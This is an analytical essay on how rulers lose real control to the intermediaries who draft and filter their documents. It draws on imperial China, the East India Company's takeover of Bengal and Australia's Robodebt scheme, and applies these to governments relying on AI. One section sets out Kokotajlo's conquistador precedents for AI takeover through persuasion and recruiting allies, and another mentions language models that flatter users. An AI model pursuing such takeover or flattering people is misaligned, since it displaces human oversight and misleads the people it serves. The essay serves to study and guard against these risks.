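The Mamluks killed Turanshah partly because he could still dismiss them. Servants who choose what a ruler reads and write what he signs may gain control of his decisions without harming him. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that this happened repeatedly in imperial China and could happen to governments that use AI. The emperors kept the right to decide, which Niu calls *auctoritas*, while the practical capacity to govern, or *potestas*, moved to the people who handled their paperwork.

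### Reports, timing and wording

Zhao Gao was chancellor to the Second Emperor of the Qin, the dynasty that first unified China. In 207 BC, according to the historian Sima Qian, he wanted to seize power but doubted that the officials would obey him. To test them, he brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the men around him what it was. Some kept quiet, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted.

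Zhao Gao's test could work even if everyone recognized the animal. He learned who would lie for him, and everyone else learned that honesty would be punished, so officials had a strong reason to hide their views, as in Kuran's model. The emperor could still give orders, but he no longer got the honest reports he needed to decide what to order.

Under the Tang dynasty, the emperors lost control of when reports reached them. After a great rebellion in the 750s and 760s, they used palace eunuchs to reach their generals faster than the civil service could. The eunuchs began as messengers and later decided which reports the emperor saw first. Niu points out that if news of a famine arrives after the emperor has approved a military campaign, it plays no part in his decision, even though nobody has forged anything.

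The founder of the Ming dynasty, the Hongwu Emperor, abolished the post of chancellor in 1380 to keep executive power for himself. He then had to answer the memorials, the written reports and requests that officials sent to the throne. *Dilemmas of Empire* (Wang, 2017) repeats a report that the emperor once read 1,660 of them in eight days. At twelve hours a day, that leaves about three and a half minutes for each. Later emperors relied on the Grand Secretariat, a small group of scholars who attached a slip of paper with a proposed reply to each memorial. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write something else. The secretaries therefore worded his answers, and often chose between the possible answers as well.

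Niu takes all three episodes from histories that scholar-officials wrote under later dynasties. These writers had reason to blame eunuchs and overly powerful ministers for the fall of earlier dynasties, and the story of the deer may be embellished.

### Why rulers sign without checking

A ruler can approve a well-written draft in a moment, but to check it he has to go back to the records, work through the reasoning and perhaps write a new reply. Niu calls the resulting problem the verification gap.

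Suppose a check takes two hours and a bad decision takes fifty hours to fix. Checking every draft is worthwhile only if more than one in 25 is bad, so a ruler with competent secretaries will sensibly stop checking. If the secretaries later begin to serve their own interests, he may go on signing because the drafts look the same. His approval is still legally necessary, but it no longer gives him much control.

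This calculation leaves out punishment. A ruler who checks one draft in fifty and punishes fraud severely may deter fraud in the other 49, as Moscow did while its officials still feared it. He can also get other people to check for him. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing precedents ChatGPT had invented. Niu uses the case to show how easily people accept a fluent draft, but the opposing lawyers had good reason to look up the precedents and could not find them.

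The Ming state built some checking into its paperwork. Around 1590, a county magistrate in Sichuan, 1,650 kilometres from Beijing, asked to retire because he was seriously ill. His request passed through three offices before reaching Li Shangsi, the Grand Coordinator of the province. Li sent it back down for investigation because officials sometimes faked illness to escape punishment. In the memorial he eventually sent to Beijing, Li quoted the earlier documents one inside another.

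Ming officials complained about the length of such documents, but Wang argues that the repetition recorded who had said what and made forgery harder. The answer to Li's inquiry still came from a single acting official, and the offices above him passed it on. The emperor therefore knew whom to blame if the magistrate was lying, but had no way to verify that the magistrate was ill.

### A memorial of March 1623

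By the 1620s, two groups stood between the emperor and his officials. The grand secretaries drafted replies, while palace eunuchs carried papers in and out and often wrote the red-ink answers on the emperor's behalf. Niu discusses only the secretaries.

The Tianqi Emperor came to the throne as a teenager in 1620 and took little interest in government. According to The China Project's *Donglin movement* (2021), the eunuch Wei Zhongxian and Madame Ke, who had both looked after him as a child, took power in his place. Their main opponents were the Donglin, a faction of officials who wanted a moral revival of the state. Some of the Donglin belonged to a corps of about 170 "speaking officials", whose job included criticising the emperor's mistakes.

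Dardess (2002), in *Blood and History in China*, describes what happened after one of them, Zhou Zongjian, submitted a memorial on 28 March 1623. Memorials normally went through the eunuchs to the emperor, then to the Grand Secretariat for a draft reply, and back to the palace for approval. Zhou alleged that a colleague, Guo Gong, had drawn up a list of some fifty enemies for Wei, and that eleven of them had already lost their posts. The reply three days later stated that the emperor had personally decided on all eleven dismissals, with the Grand Secretariat's endorsement, and told Zhou to produce facts for his other charges. Zhou answered that he had no power to arrest or question anyone and that his duty was to report what he heard. The palace then drafted an order to flog him eighty times. The grand secretaries objected, and the final penalty was a fine of three months' salary.

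In Niu's account, the secretaries write the decision and the emperor signs it, but here the palace wrote the harsh draft and the secretaries got it changed. It is less clear who in the palace wrote it, since Dardess usually attributes such replies to "the Palace", which could mean Tianqi, Wei or both. Zhou could not know either, and his complaint about Wei had to pass through Wei's fellow eunuchs.

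Complaints about the secretaries met a similar obstacle, because the secretaries belonged to the body that drafted the replies. Li's *明楊繼盛自筆奏疏草稿*, a note on a surviving manuscript, describes how the official Yang Jisheng accused the grand secretary Yan Song of "ten crimes and five evils" in the 1550s. The government executed Yang in 1555, and Yan stayed in office until the emperor dismissed him in 1562.

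Under the Ming, the palace overruled its officials on appointments when it wanted to, although Niu's claim that the draft effectively became the decision may fairly describe routine business. In February 1623 senior officials submitted a ranked list of nine candidates for the Grand Secretariat. The palace passed over the first two and appointed the third, fourth, eighth and ninth. It explained that the second candidate had too thick a Shaanxi accent. In June 1624 it issued contradictory orders about another appointment without consulting the secretaries. The chief grand secretary did not dispute its right to do so.

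Tianqi's grandfather, the Wanli Emperor, often refused to approve anything, and from about 1586 he ignored many of the memorials that reached him. As Wang notes, officials still collected taxes, held examinations and fought at least three major wars. But the emperor still mattered, because officials could not name an heir without him. They pressed him for fifteen years to name his eldest son, and he gave in only in 1601.

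### Why Wei Zhongxian could be removed

In 1624 another official, Yang Lian, accused Wei of 24 crimes. According to the Chinese Text Project, an online library, some of the charges were fabricated and Wei was illiterate. If so, Wei had a verification gap too, since other people had to read the documents to him. The accusation failed, and from 1625 Wei and the emperor destroyed the Donglin in a purge that included torturing Zhou and several others to death.

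Tianqi died on 30 September 1627. His brother, who was 16, became the Chongzhen Emperor two days later. He moved cautiously at first and did not accept Wei's offer to resign. Madame Ke left the palace, and officials began to attack Wei's allies and then Wei himself. In early December the emperor banished him from Beijing. About ten weeks after Tianqi's death, Wei heard that soldiers were coming to arrest him and hanged himself on the road.

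Dardess helps explain why Wei fell so easily. The Donglin officials believed so firmly in the emperor's final authority that they gave themselves up for arrest, even when crowds in their home cities rioted on their behalf. That belief protected Wei while Tianqi supported him. But officials and soldiers had obeyed Wei as the emperor's servant, so he had very little power left once a new emperor did not support him. The succession was also undisputed, and many officials, including men Wei had driven out, could take over from his supporters.

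The Tang eunuchs were much harder to remove. In December 835 Emperor Wenzong and a few of his ministers planned to kill them, but the eunuchs discovered the plot. They commanded the Shence Army, the main force around the capital, and used its soldiers to kill the ministers and many other officials. Wenzong kept his title but was now under their control. Niu attributes the eunuchs' power to their control over documents, which may well be how it began. Their control of the army better explains why an emperor who knew what was wrong could not correct it. A warlord destroyed the eunuchs in 903, and four years later he ended the dynasty and took the throne.

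Zhao Gao had enough force to make the Second Emperor kill himself. He then chose a successor, who had him killed. By that time rebel armies were close to the capital, and the Qin surrendered within weeks.

Chongzhen recovered far more than that, but in Dardess's view he could not cope with the after-effects of the purge. Rebellions spread, and in 1644 Chongzhen killed himself as rebels took Beijing.

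### Ten countries, 2016 to 2024

Niu also looks for signs of the same problem in modern governments. If a skilled administration absorbs failures before outsiders notice them, AI failures should appear in public records less often as the administration becomes more digital. The study covers ten advanced industrial democracies. It takes failures from the AI Incident Database, which collects cases mainly from press reports. It measures digital administration by the United Nations' Online Service Index, which scores government online services from 0 to 1. The statistical models compare each country with itself over time, allow for a common trend, and use the previous year's index score. This leaves 80 observations, one per country for each of eight years.

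The main estimate is −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498. This means that after a country's score rose by 0.1, the chance that the database recorded any AI incident there the following year was about 10 percentage points lower. With so few countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 points lower to 1 point higher, so there may be no association. In a second model, which estimates odds instead of probabilities, the same rise nearly halves the odds of a recorded incident. That result is statistically significant, but it rests on only six countries, because the other four had incidents either in every year or in none and dropped out.

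The number of incidents per million people showed almost no association with the index (−0.018, with a standard error of 0.124). Niu concludes that digital administration affects whether failures become visible but not their scale once visible. The evidence for the claim about scale is weak, because the estimate uses the same 80 observations, including years with no recorded incident.

The two measures also don't match, because the database includes failures by private companies while the index scores government services. Good online tax forms, for example, have no obvious effect on whether newspapers report a self-driving car crash. The UN also publishes the index only every two years, so the yearly data contain less information than 80 observations would suggest.

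A government that prevents failures and one that hides them can leave the same empty record, as Niu acknowledges, so better data of the same kind would not settle the question. The benefit scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, covered below, show that harm can build up for years in highly digital states before it becomes a public issue, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers would need random audits of individual decisions, including those that nobody complained about.

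### When mediation becomes displacement

A ruler who relies on other people's drafts has been displaced only if he can no longer overrule them. Wenzong was displaced by this standard, because he tried and failed. So was the Second Emperor, though Zhao Gao held power only briefly afterward. Wanli was not displaced, and the Ming throne recovered its power in 1627. Tianqi is harder to classify. He seems to have given Wei power willingly and never tried to take it back. His brother's success suggests, but doesn't prove, that he could have.

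Tianqi's case also shows a weakness in the test. A ruler who hears only what his servants want him to hear may never learn that he has a reason to overrule them, and his power to do so goes untested. The Ming throne's power was tested because Tianqi died. Rather than wait for a ruler's death, later emperors under the Qing dynasty had certain officials send them sealed reports that bypassed the usual drafting offices, so they could compare these with the official version.

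Niu proposes similar protections against AI systems. A system that searches for documents would have to record what it left out, since its choice of documents resembles the Tang eunuchs' control over reports. Officials would have to inspect the evidence or give reasons before approving an important draft. Someone independent of the developers would be able to block a system's release, and each proposal would come with counter-arguments. These measures would not have helped Wenzong, who needed soldiers, but they could narrow the verification gap. Tired officials might still learn to approve the counter-arguments unread as well.

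The comparison between the Qin court and AI is less convincing. Niu likens the officials who called a deer a horse to language models that agree with a user's mistakes because their training rewarded answers people liked. But the officials lied because they feared a minister who stood between them and the emperor, whereas a flattering model repeats what the user already thinks. The user can reduce this flattery by asking the model for the opposing case.

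Chongzhen could dismiss Wei because many other people knew how to handle the emperor's papers. A ministry that had replaced its drafting staff with an AI system might still have the legal right to switch the system off, the support of the police, and good evidence that the drafts were wrong. But it would also need people who could take over the drafting immediately.

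## Bengal, 1757 to 1772: a trading company takes over a state that keeps its ruler

By the 1760s the nawabs of Bengal could not dismiss the East India Company, because they had nobody else to fight for them. The Company was a London business that had come to Bengal to buy silk and cotton cloth. The nawabs governed Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa, formally on behalf of the Mughal emperor in Delhi but in practice for themselves. Between 1757 and 1772 the Company took over their army, their revenue and most of their courts, while a nawab remained on the throne.

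### Bankers, a general and 3,000 men

In 1756 Nawab Siraj-ud-Daula captured Calcutta, the Company's main settlement in Bengal, after the Company refused to stop its military preparations against the French. The Company retook the town early the next year. In March 1757 Robert Clive, a clerk turned soldier, took the French fort at Chandernagore. The French were the nawab's other source of European gunners and officers, so Bengal's rulers lost much of their alternative to the Company before they knew they would need one.

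Siraj had also frightened his own elite. According to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey*, Mahtab Rai, head of the Jagat Seth banking family, feared that Siraj would seize his fortune. The bankers and Clive secretly offered the throne to Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's commanders. In return, Mir Jafar promised to keep the French out of Bengal and pay the Company £500,000, according to The Past's *A victory of significance*.

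The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Clive had about 3,000 men, of whom 2,100 were sepoys (Indian infantry), with ten field guns and two howitzers. Siraj had about 50,000 men and 50 guns. A downpour put Siraj's artillery out of action, but Clive's gunners had covered their guns with tarpaulins and fired on Siraj's men when they advanced. Mir Jafar, who commanded Siraj's cavalry, refused to take part. Clive had 22 men killed and 50 wounded. Siraj lost his throne even though his casualties came to just over 500, or about 1% of his army.

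Mir Jafar had Siraj killed and became nawab. He soon ran out of money, and in 1760 unpaid soldiers surrounded his palace. His son-in-law, Mir Qasim, paid them on condition that he be made heir, then travelled to Calcutta, where the Company's council decided to make him nawab at once. Its president, Henry Vansittart, went to the capital with 780 soldiers and four guns, and Mir Jafar stepped down. In exchange, Mir Qasim ceded three districts that supplied about a third of Bengal's revenue and promised the councillors 20 lakh (2 million) rupees for themselves. These details come from *Bengal, 1761–1772*, a chapter of a Victorian history that is generally favourable to British rule but scathing about these men.

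Each change of ruler therefore cost Bengal money that the next nawab needed to pay his own troops, so he depended more on the Company's.

### Mir Qasim tries to do without the Company

Mir Qasim spent three years trying to fix the problem. He moved his capital 320 miles from Calcutta, forced officials to give up money they had stolen, and abolished expensive parts of the royal menagerie. Gurghin Khan, an Armenian who had once sold cloth, built him an army of 15,000 cavalry and 25,000 infantry modelled on the Company's. The army's muskets were better than the standard British ones.

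The war that followed began over customs duties. Under old imperial grants, the Company paid no duty on goods for export. After Plassey its employees claimed the same exemption for their private trade inside Bengal, and some sold the exemption to Indian merchants. Junior clerks on less than 50 rupees a month could make 15,000 or 20,000 rupees a year this way. Vansittart agreed with Mir Qasim that the employees would pay 9%, while some Indian merchants paid 25%. The rest of the council would accept only 2.5%, and only on salt. Mir Qasim then abolished the duties for everyone, but the council insisted that he go on taxing his own subjects.

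In July 1763 the Company went to war with Mir Qasim and put Mir Jafar, now 72 and ill with leprosy, back on the throne. Mir Qasim's infantry broke into the English lines at Gheriah in August but lost the battle. As he retreated, he had the Jagat Seth bankers thrown into the Ganges. He fled to neighbouring Awadh and returned with its ruler and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam. At Buxar in October 1764, about 7,000 Company troops defeated the allies' army of about 40,000. No later nawab of Bengal had an army that could challenge the Company.

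### Money and force on one side, duties on the other

The Mughals had divided each province between two officials who could check each other. The *nazim* commanded the troops and punished crime, and the *diwan* collected the revenue. The nawabs had taken over both jobs, but Clive, back in Bengal as governor, separated them again. The emperor, Shah Alam, had lost his capital and most of his income, and in August 1765 he appointed the Company diwan of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. According to Banglapedia's *Diwani*, the emperor would receive 26 lakh rupees a year, the nawab 53 lakh, and the Company whatever was left. Clive expected about 250 lakh a year in revenue, so the nawab would receive roughly a fifth of what his provinces paid.

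The nawab remained nazim but had few means of doing the job. According to *Warren Hastings in Bengal 1772-1774* (Monckton Jones, 1918), the Company had eighteen battalions of sepoys in Bengal by 1764, as well as its European infantry and artillery. The nawab employed many men to collect taxes and march in parades, but hardly any regular soldiers.

Clive did not want the Company to govern openly. In January 1767 he told his colleagues that the nawab had nothing left but "the Name and Shadow of Authority", and that they must seem to venerate it. He warned that sending Company employees to collect the taxes would be "throwing off the Mask", which would offend foreign powers and might lead to complaints at the British court. The system became known as the dual government. Its chief administrator, Muhammad Reza Khan, was deputy to both the nawab and the Company, and Banglapedia's *Reza Khan* describes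 him as the virtual ruler of Bengal from 1765 to 1770. He held both posts largely because Clive backed him, and his influence declined after Clive left in 1767.

In theory, the nawab's government was still responsible for keeping order and providing justice. Without soldiers, it could not make even its own tax collectors obey the law. The Company had soldiers but did not accept that responsibility. In May 1766 its directors in London wrote that a diwan should supervise the collection of the revenue, receive the money, and do nothing more.

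The directors also struggled to control their own agents, because letters took between six months and a year to reach Calcutta. In February 1764 they ordered their employees to stop the private inland trade. In 1765 senior employees set up a society to monopolise the trade in salt, betel nut and tobacco, and divided the shares among themselves by rank. The directors refused to approve it, but Clive defended it and it lasted until September 1768. Unchecked delegation therefore existed at two levels, since the nawab could not check the Company and its owners could barely check their employees in Calcutta.

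The nawab's allowance kept falling as Mir Jafar's three young sons succeeded one another and the Company made a less generous agreement with each. It went from 53 lakh in 1765 to about 42 lakh in 1766 and 32 lakh in 1770. In 1771 the directors cut it to about 16 lakh, supposedly only until the nawab came of age. A century later his descendant asked the British government to honour the old treaties. The government replied, according to the Qatar Digital Library's *Abstract of Letters from India 1870*, that the treaty of 1770 had always been a dead letter and that the nawab had been too weak to resist. British officials wanted to avoid paying the family, which makes them poor judges of the law, but they seem to have been right about the balance of power.

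### The famine of 1769 to 1770

The rains failed in 1769, and by 1770 people were starving across much of Bengal and Bihar. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Some modern historians think the share was much lower. Nobody can calculate a reliable death toll from either share, because the estimates of Bengal's population that Monckton Jones collects range from 10 million around 1750 to between 24 and 30 million in 1790. Hastings also told the Company's directors that net revenue was higher in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, because officials had kept it up by force.

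Banglapedia attributes the famine to the economic collapse that followed plunder by Company employees. Drought clearly set it off, and Bengal had suffered famines under earlier rulers, so the dual government can't be blamed for all the deaths, but it does help explain the response. A ruler who lives on land taxes has a selfish reason to spare starving farmers, because dead farmers pay nothing in later years. The Company as a business had the same reason, but many of its employees hoped to go home rich within a few years, and its directors wanted money for dividends and debts. The nawab's officials were responsible for looking after the population but controlled neither the tax demand nor the surplus.

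Indian officials in several districts reported the famine to the Company's representative at the nawab's court, so lack of information was probably not the main problem. Under the dual government, these reports went to men who could have reduced the taxes but did not see keeping people alive as their job.

### Direct rule, and then Parliament

In 1772 the directors decided that the Company should act openly as diwan. Hastings dismissed Reza Khan, and the Company imprisoned and tried him for corruption and oppression. He showed that corrupt Company officials had made him a scapegoat, and he got his posts back in 1775, when they no longer mattered much. Hastings gave each district a civil court and a criminal court, with courts of appeal in Calcutta. The nawab still issued the formal warrant for a death sentence, but only after Hastings's council had a chance to review the case. The council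 claimed this power as diwan. Monckton Jones points out that a diwan had no authority over criminal justice, and that the Company used the title only to make its intervention look lawful to Indians.

The nawabs had been displaced well before this, probably by 1765, because after Buxar they could no longer reverse a decision that the Company cared about. They kept a court, a title and a seal for much longer. The Company had less reason than the Mamluks of 1250 to remove its figureheads quickly, because it mainly wanted revenue, and a nawab made it easier to collect.

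Despite that revenue, the Company almost went bankrupt in 1772 and had to ask the British government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773. The Act put a governor-general and four councillors in charge of Bengal, named the first five men to hold these posts, and set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta. It also made the directors show ministers their correspondence about revenue, politics and war. Three of the councillors came out from England and outvoted Hastings, the governor-general, for about two years. Monckton Jones, who admired Hastings, complains that Parliament disrupted his reforms before anyone could judge them.

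The India Act of 1784 went much further. It created a Board of Control, which included government ministers and could read and change the directors' orders on civil, military and revenue matters. The government could also recall the governor-general. The House of Commons impeached Hastings in 1787, and the Lords acquitted him in 1795. After the rebellion of 1857 the Crown took over the government of India altogether.

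Parliament succeeded where the nawabs had failed because the Company still depended on Britain. It needed a charter to keep its trading monopoly and a loan to survive, and it sold its goods in London. Its directors lived under the jurisdiction of British law courts, and many of its employees wanted to spend their fortunes at home. Clive's fear of complaints to the British court shows that this dependence affected the Company's behaviour even before the Acts.

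Clive had a similar advantage over his own officers. When the Company ended a generous bonus, they resigned together, expecting him to give in. He accepted their resignations and brought replacements from Madras, the Company's base in the south, whereas the nawabs after Mir Qasim had nowhere to find a replacement army.

Parliament's control gave no power back to the nawab, and people in Bengal had no votes in London. A government that relies on an AI company today would be in a stronger position than the nawabs if the company's offices, bank accounts and staff were under that government's laws. AI systems that displaced such a company would be harder to hold to account this way because they would have no fortunes to take home, though they might still need someone's chips and electricity.

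### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Plassey looks like evidence that a small group with a modest advantage can take over a large society. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made this argument from earlier conquests. Some people he talked to thought that an AI system could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined, perhaps through some godlike technology. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, offers three counterexamples:

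- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, and then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, but he returned with a huge army of local allies and captured it in 1521.
- Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him, killed him, and went on to rule through puppets. Resistance lasted until 1572.
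- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo attributes the three commanders' success partly to technology and partly to strategic and diplomatic skill. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. The Spanish and Portuguese had dealt with unfamiliar peoples many times, while the Aztecs and Incas were meeting Europeans for the first time. Yet all three commanders knew little about the places they attacked and had serious quarrels with their own side. He argues that if they could still win, an AI system might win with better software and persuasion, without any radically new weapon.

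Matthew Barnett and others objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Epidemics from Europe killed an enormous share of the population, and Barnett thinks the conquests are better evidence about pandemics than about strategy. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew it after reading several history books. As he told one reader, smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, and it also struck Cortés's allies. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. Kokotajlo also argued that even if disease had cut an empire's strength by 90%, the invaders would still have been vastly outnumbered. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses.

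The reply about timing works well for Mexico but less well for Peru. Smallpox had probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two other sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Pizarro came just as it was ending. So even if he could have beaten a healthier empire, disease had already caused a crisis in the Inca command.

It is also unclear whether the Spanish advantage was modest. Some military historians think that steel, horses and disciplined formations put Spanish soldiers thousands of years ahead of the armies they met. When asked about armour in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards gave up metal for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He added that the Aztecs nearly wiped the Spaniards out several times. This shows that the Spanish were not invincible, but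 their advantage may still have been very large.

He also expected people to accuse him of cherry-picking, and answered that three such conquerors from one small region in one generation can hardly be a coincidence. He says he had not heard of Afonso until he predicted a third case and went looking for it. This is better than picking three favourites, but a search for successful conquerors misses the failures. When a listener asked about those, he mentioned perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas and starved, and said no other empires there were as large as the Aztec and Inca ones. But Afonso failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, later took about 300 men into Florida, and four of them survived.

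### How much was capability?

The objection about local allies matters most here, and Kokotajlo largely accepts it. In his talk he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings new allies, who help to win the next one. In Mexico and Bengal, local people made up most of the winning side:

| Battle | Europeans | Local people on their side | Opponents |
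|---|---|---|---|
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | About 1,000 | 80,000 to 200,000 allies | 80,000 to 300,000 |
| Plassey, 1757 | About 800 | 2,100 sepoys; Mir Jafar's cavalry stood aside | About 50,000 |
| Buxar, 1764 | About 900 | About 6,000 sepoys and cavalry | About 40,000 |

The sepoys were the Company's employees, not allies like the peoples who joined Cortés against the Aztecs. The Company drilled them and paid them more reliably than most Indian rulers could, increasingly with Bengal's own revenue.

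Two earlier episodes help to separate the effect of the Company's power from the effect of divisions within the state. In 1686 the Company went to war with the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb, whose government was still strong. It lost, and had to pay a fine and ask for his pardon. In 1740 the Jagat Seths, a banking family, helped a provincial governor, Alivardi Khan, overthrow the nawab. Alivardi then ruled Bengal himself, because his army was his own. In 1757 the same family helped to overthrow another nawab, but much of the force came from the Company, which could stay, send for reinforcements and demand payment.

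The Company was also stronger in 1757 than in 1686, so these episodes can't show exactly how much each factor contributed. Division among Bengal's elite probably mattered more at Plassey, where Clive might well have lost if Mir Jafar had fought. Capability mattered more in 1763 and 1764, when Mir Qasim's army lost despite being well equipped. But he had far less time and money than he might have had, because Plassey had already made the Company rich and a third of his revenue had gone to pay for his throne. Even after Buxar, the Company could not defeat Haidar Ali, who ruled Mysore in southern India. In 1769 he brought his army to the edge of Madras and forced the Company to make peace.

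Kokotajlo imagines a war between one group of humans and another with AI advisers, in which the second group wins and the advisers "somehow" end up as the real rulers. Bengal shows one way this could happen. Mir Jafar and the bankers thought they were hiring the East India Company to help replace the nawab. The Company made itself the only reliable source of soldiers, took payment in revenue, and used the revenue to hire more soldiers. Within three years it had deposed Mir Jafar, and within seven the nawab had no army able to expel it.

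## Automated benefit decisions in Australia and the Netherlands: delegation that was reversed

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, popularly known as Robodebt, to demand repayment of welfare benefits without a proper legal basis. A minister could have stopped it with one instruction to his department, whereas the nawabs of Bengal had no way to dismiss the East India Company. Over roughly the same years, the Dutch tax authority pushed thousands of families into debt over childcare benefits, partly by using a computer model to pick out suspicious applications.

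Robodebt relied on division and subtraction, and the Dutch model only scored applications for officials to check, so neither system was advanced AI. Even so, both governments could have stopped using their systems at once but took years to do so.

### How averaging produced debts

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, sets many payments according to what a person earns each fortnight, but its tax office data gave only annual totals from employers. When those totals didn't match its own records, Centrelink used to ask the person for an explanation and, if that failed, get fortnightly records from the employer or bank. Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*, identify two changes under Robodebt. If the person did not respond or could not find the records, Centrelink spread the annual figure evenly over the period of employment and treated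 the result as real fortnightly income. It also left the person to prove the resulting debt wrong.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. These rules are invented and simpler than the real ones. A woman works full time in a shop from July to December. In January she starts a course, keeps working a few hours at the same shop and claims the benefit, reporting her earnings correctly.

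| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$1,900 | A$100 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claiming | A$50 |

She earned 13 × 1,900 + 13 × 100 = A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would therefore claim 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 from her, though she owes nothing. Averaging can also understate a debt, and it is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed government data, found that almost no one on benefits had stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter.

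Deanna Amato's case resembled this example. She had moved from full-time to casual work with the same employer when she began studying, and she received a student benefit for six fortnights. Averaging overestimated her income in those fortnights almost fourfold. Centrelink claimed A$3,215, according to her lawyers, and wrote to an address she had left years before. It added a 10% penalty because she hadn't replied. She learned of the debt when her tax refund of more than A$1,700 disappeared. After she sued, Centrelink got payslips from her employers and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. Documents released later included calculations in which it had underpaid her by about A$480.

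The old method was accurate but slow. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), data matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but staff could investigate only the 20,000 that looked most serious. The department planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17. Much of the automated system's saving came from no longer asking employers for the evidence.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) puts the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt.

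### The warnings, 2014 to 2019

Human Services, the department that ran Centrelink, proposed the scheme. Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law, and in late 2014 its lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A February 2015 briefing to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, said that the scheme would need a change in the law, and he agreed that officials should develop the scheme. Within two weeks the draft cabinet paper said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the scheme on 25 March as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

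The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he never asked why the legal advice had apparently reversed. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), that commission's report, concluded that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet paper, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because too little of the evidence against them was admissible in a criminal court.

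By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry. Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, criticised the letters, the website and the lack of help for vulnerable people. But he accepted the debts as "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" (the Department of Human Services). Checking the debts against that information was a weak test, because the department had stopped collecting the information that would have shown its errors. Officials had also deceived his office about the legal advice. The department had paused the scheme in January 2017 and resumed it after his report.

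Tribunals did better on the law. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, counts about 29 decisions up to May 2017 that rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. Each decision settled only one person's case. An appeal would have let a court settle the question for everyone, but the government did not appeal and kept using its method. Most people never reached a tribunal, and only 1.1% of debts went through even a formal internal review.

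In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid took Madeleine Masterton's case to the Federal Court. Centrelink had claimed A$3,725 from her. Within a week it reduced the debt to A$603, then recalculated it without averaging and found that she owed nothing. The government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Victoria Legal Aid then brought Amato's case. The government had already taken Amato's tax refund, which may have made it harder to use the same argument.

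The government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, said in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. In November, a week after Amato's lawyers filed their submissions, managers told Centrelink staff to stop raising debts on averages alone. The government conceded the case on 27 November. According to Victoria Legal Aid, it admitted that Amato's averaged debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful. She received A$92 in interest.

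### Repayment and compensation

The government began refunding the money in July 2020, and in 2021 it settled a class action for a further A$112 million. Murphy, who approved that settlement, called the scheme a massive failure of public administration but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. After a change of government in 2022, the royal commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants used them to reopen the settlement and accuse named officials of knowing that the scheme was unlawful or recklessly ignoring that it was.

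On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered, and the scheme had by then cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). People whose money the government took can choose a fixed A$1,750 or apply for an individual assessment. In October 2026, Services Australia expected fixed payments to run until March 2027 and individual ones to start in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*. Stopping the scheme took more than four years, and some people will have waited over a decade for compensation.

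### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

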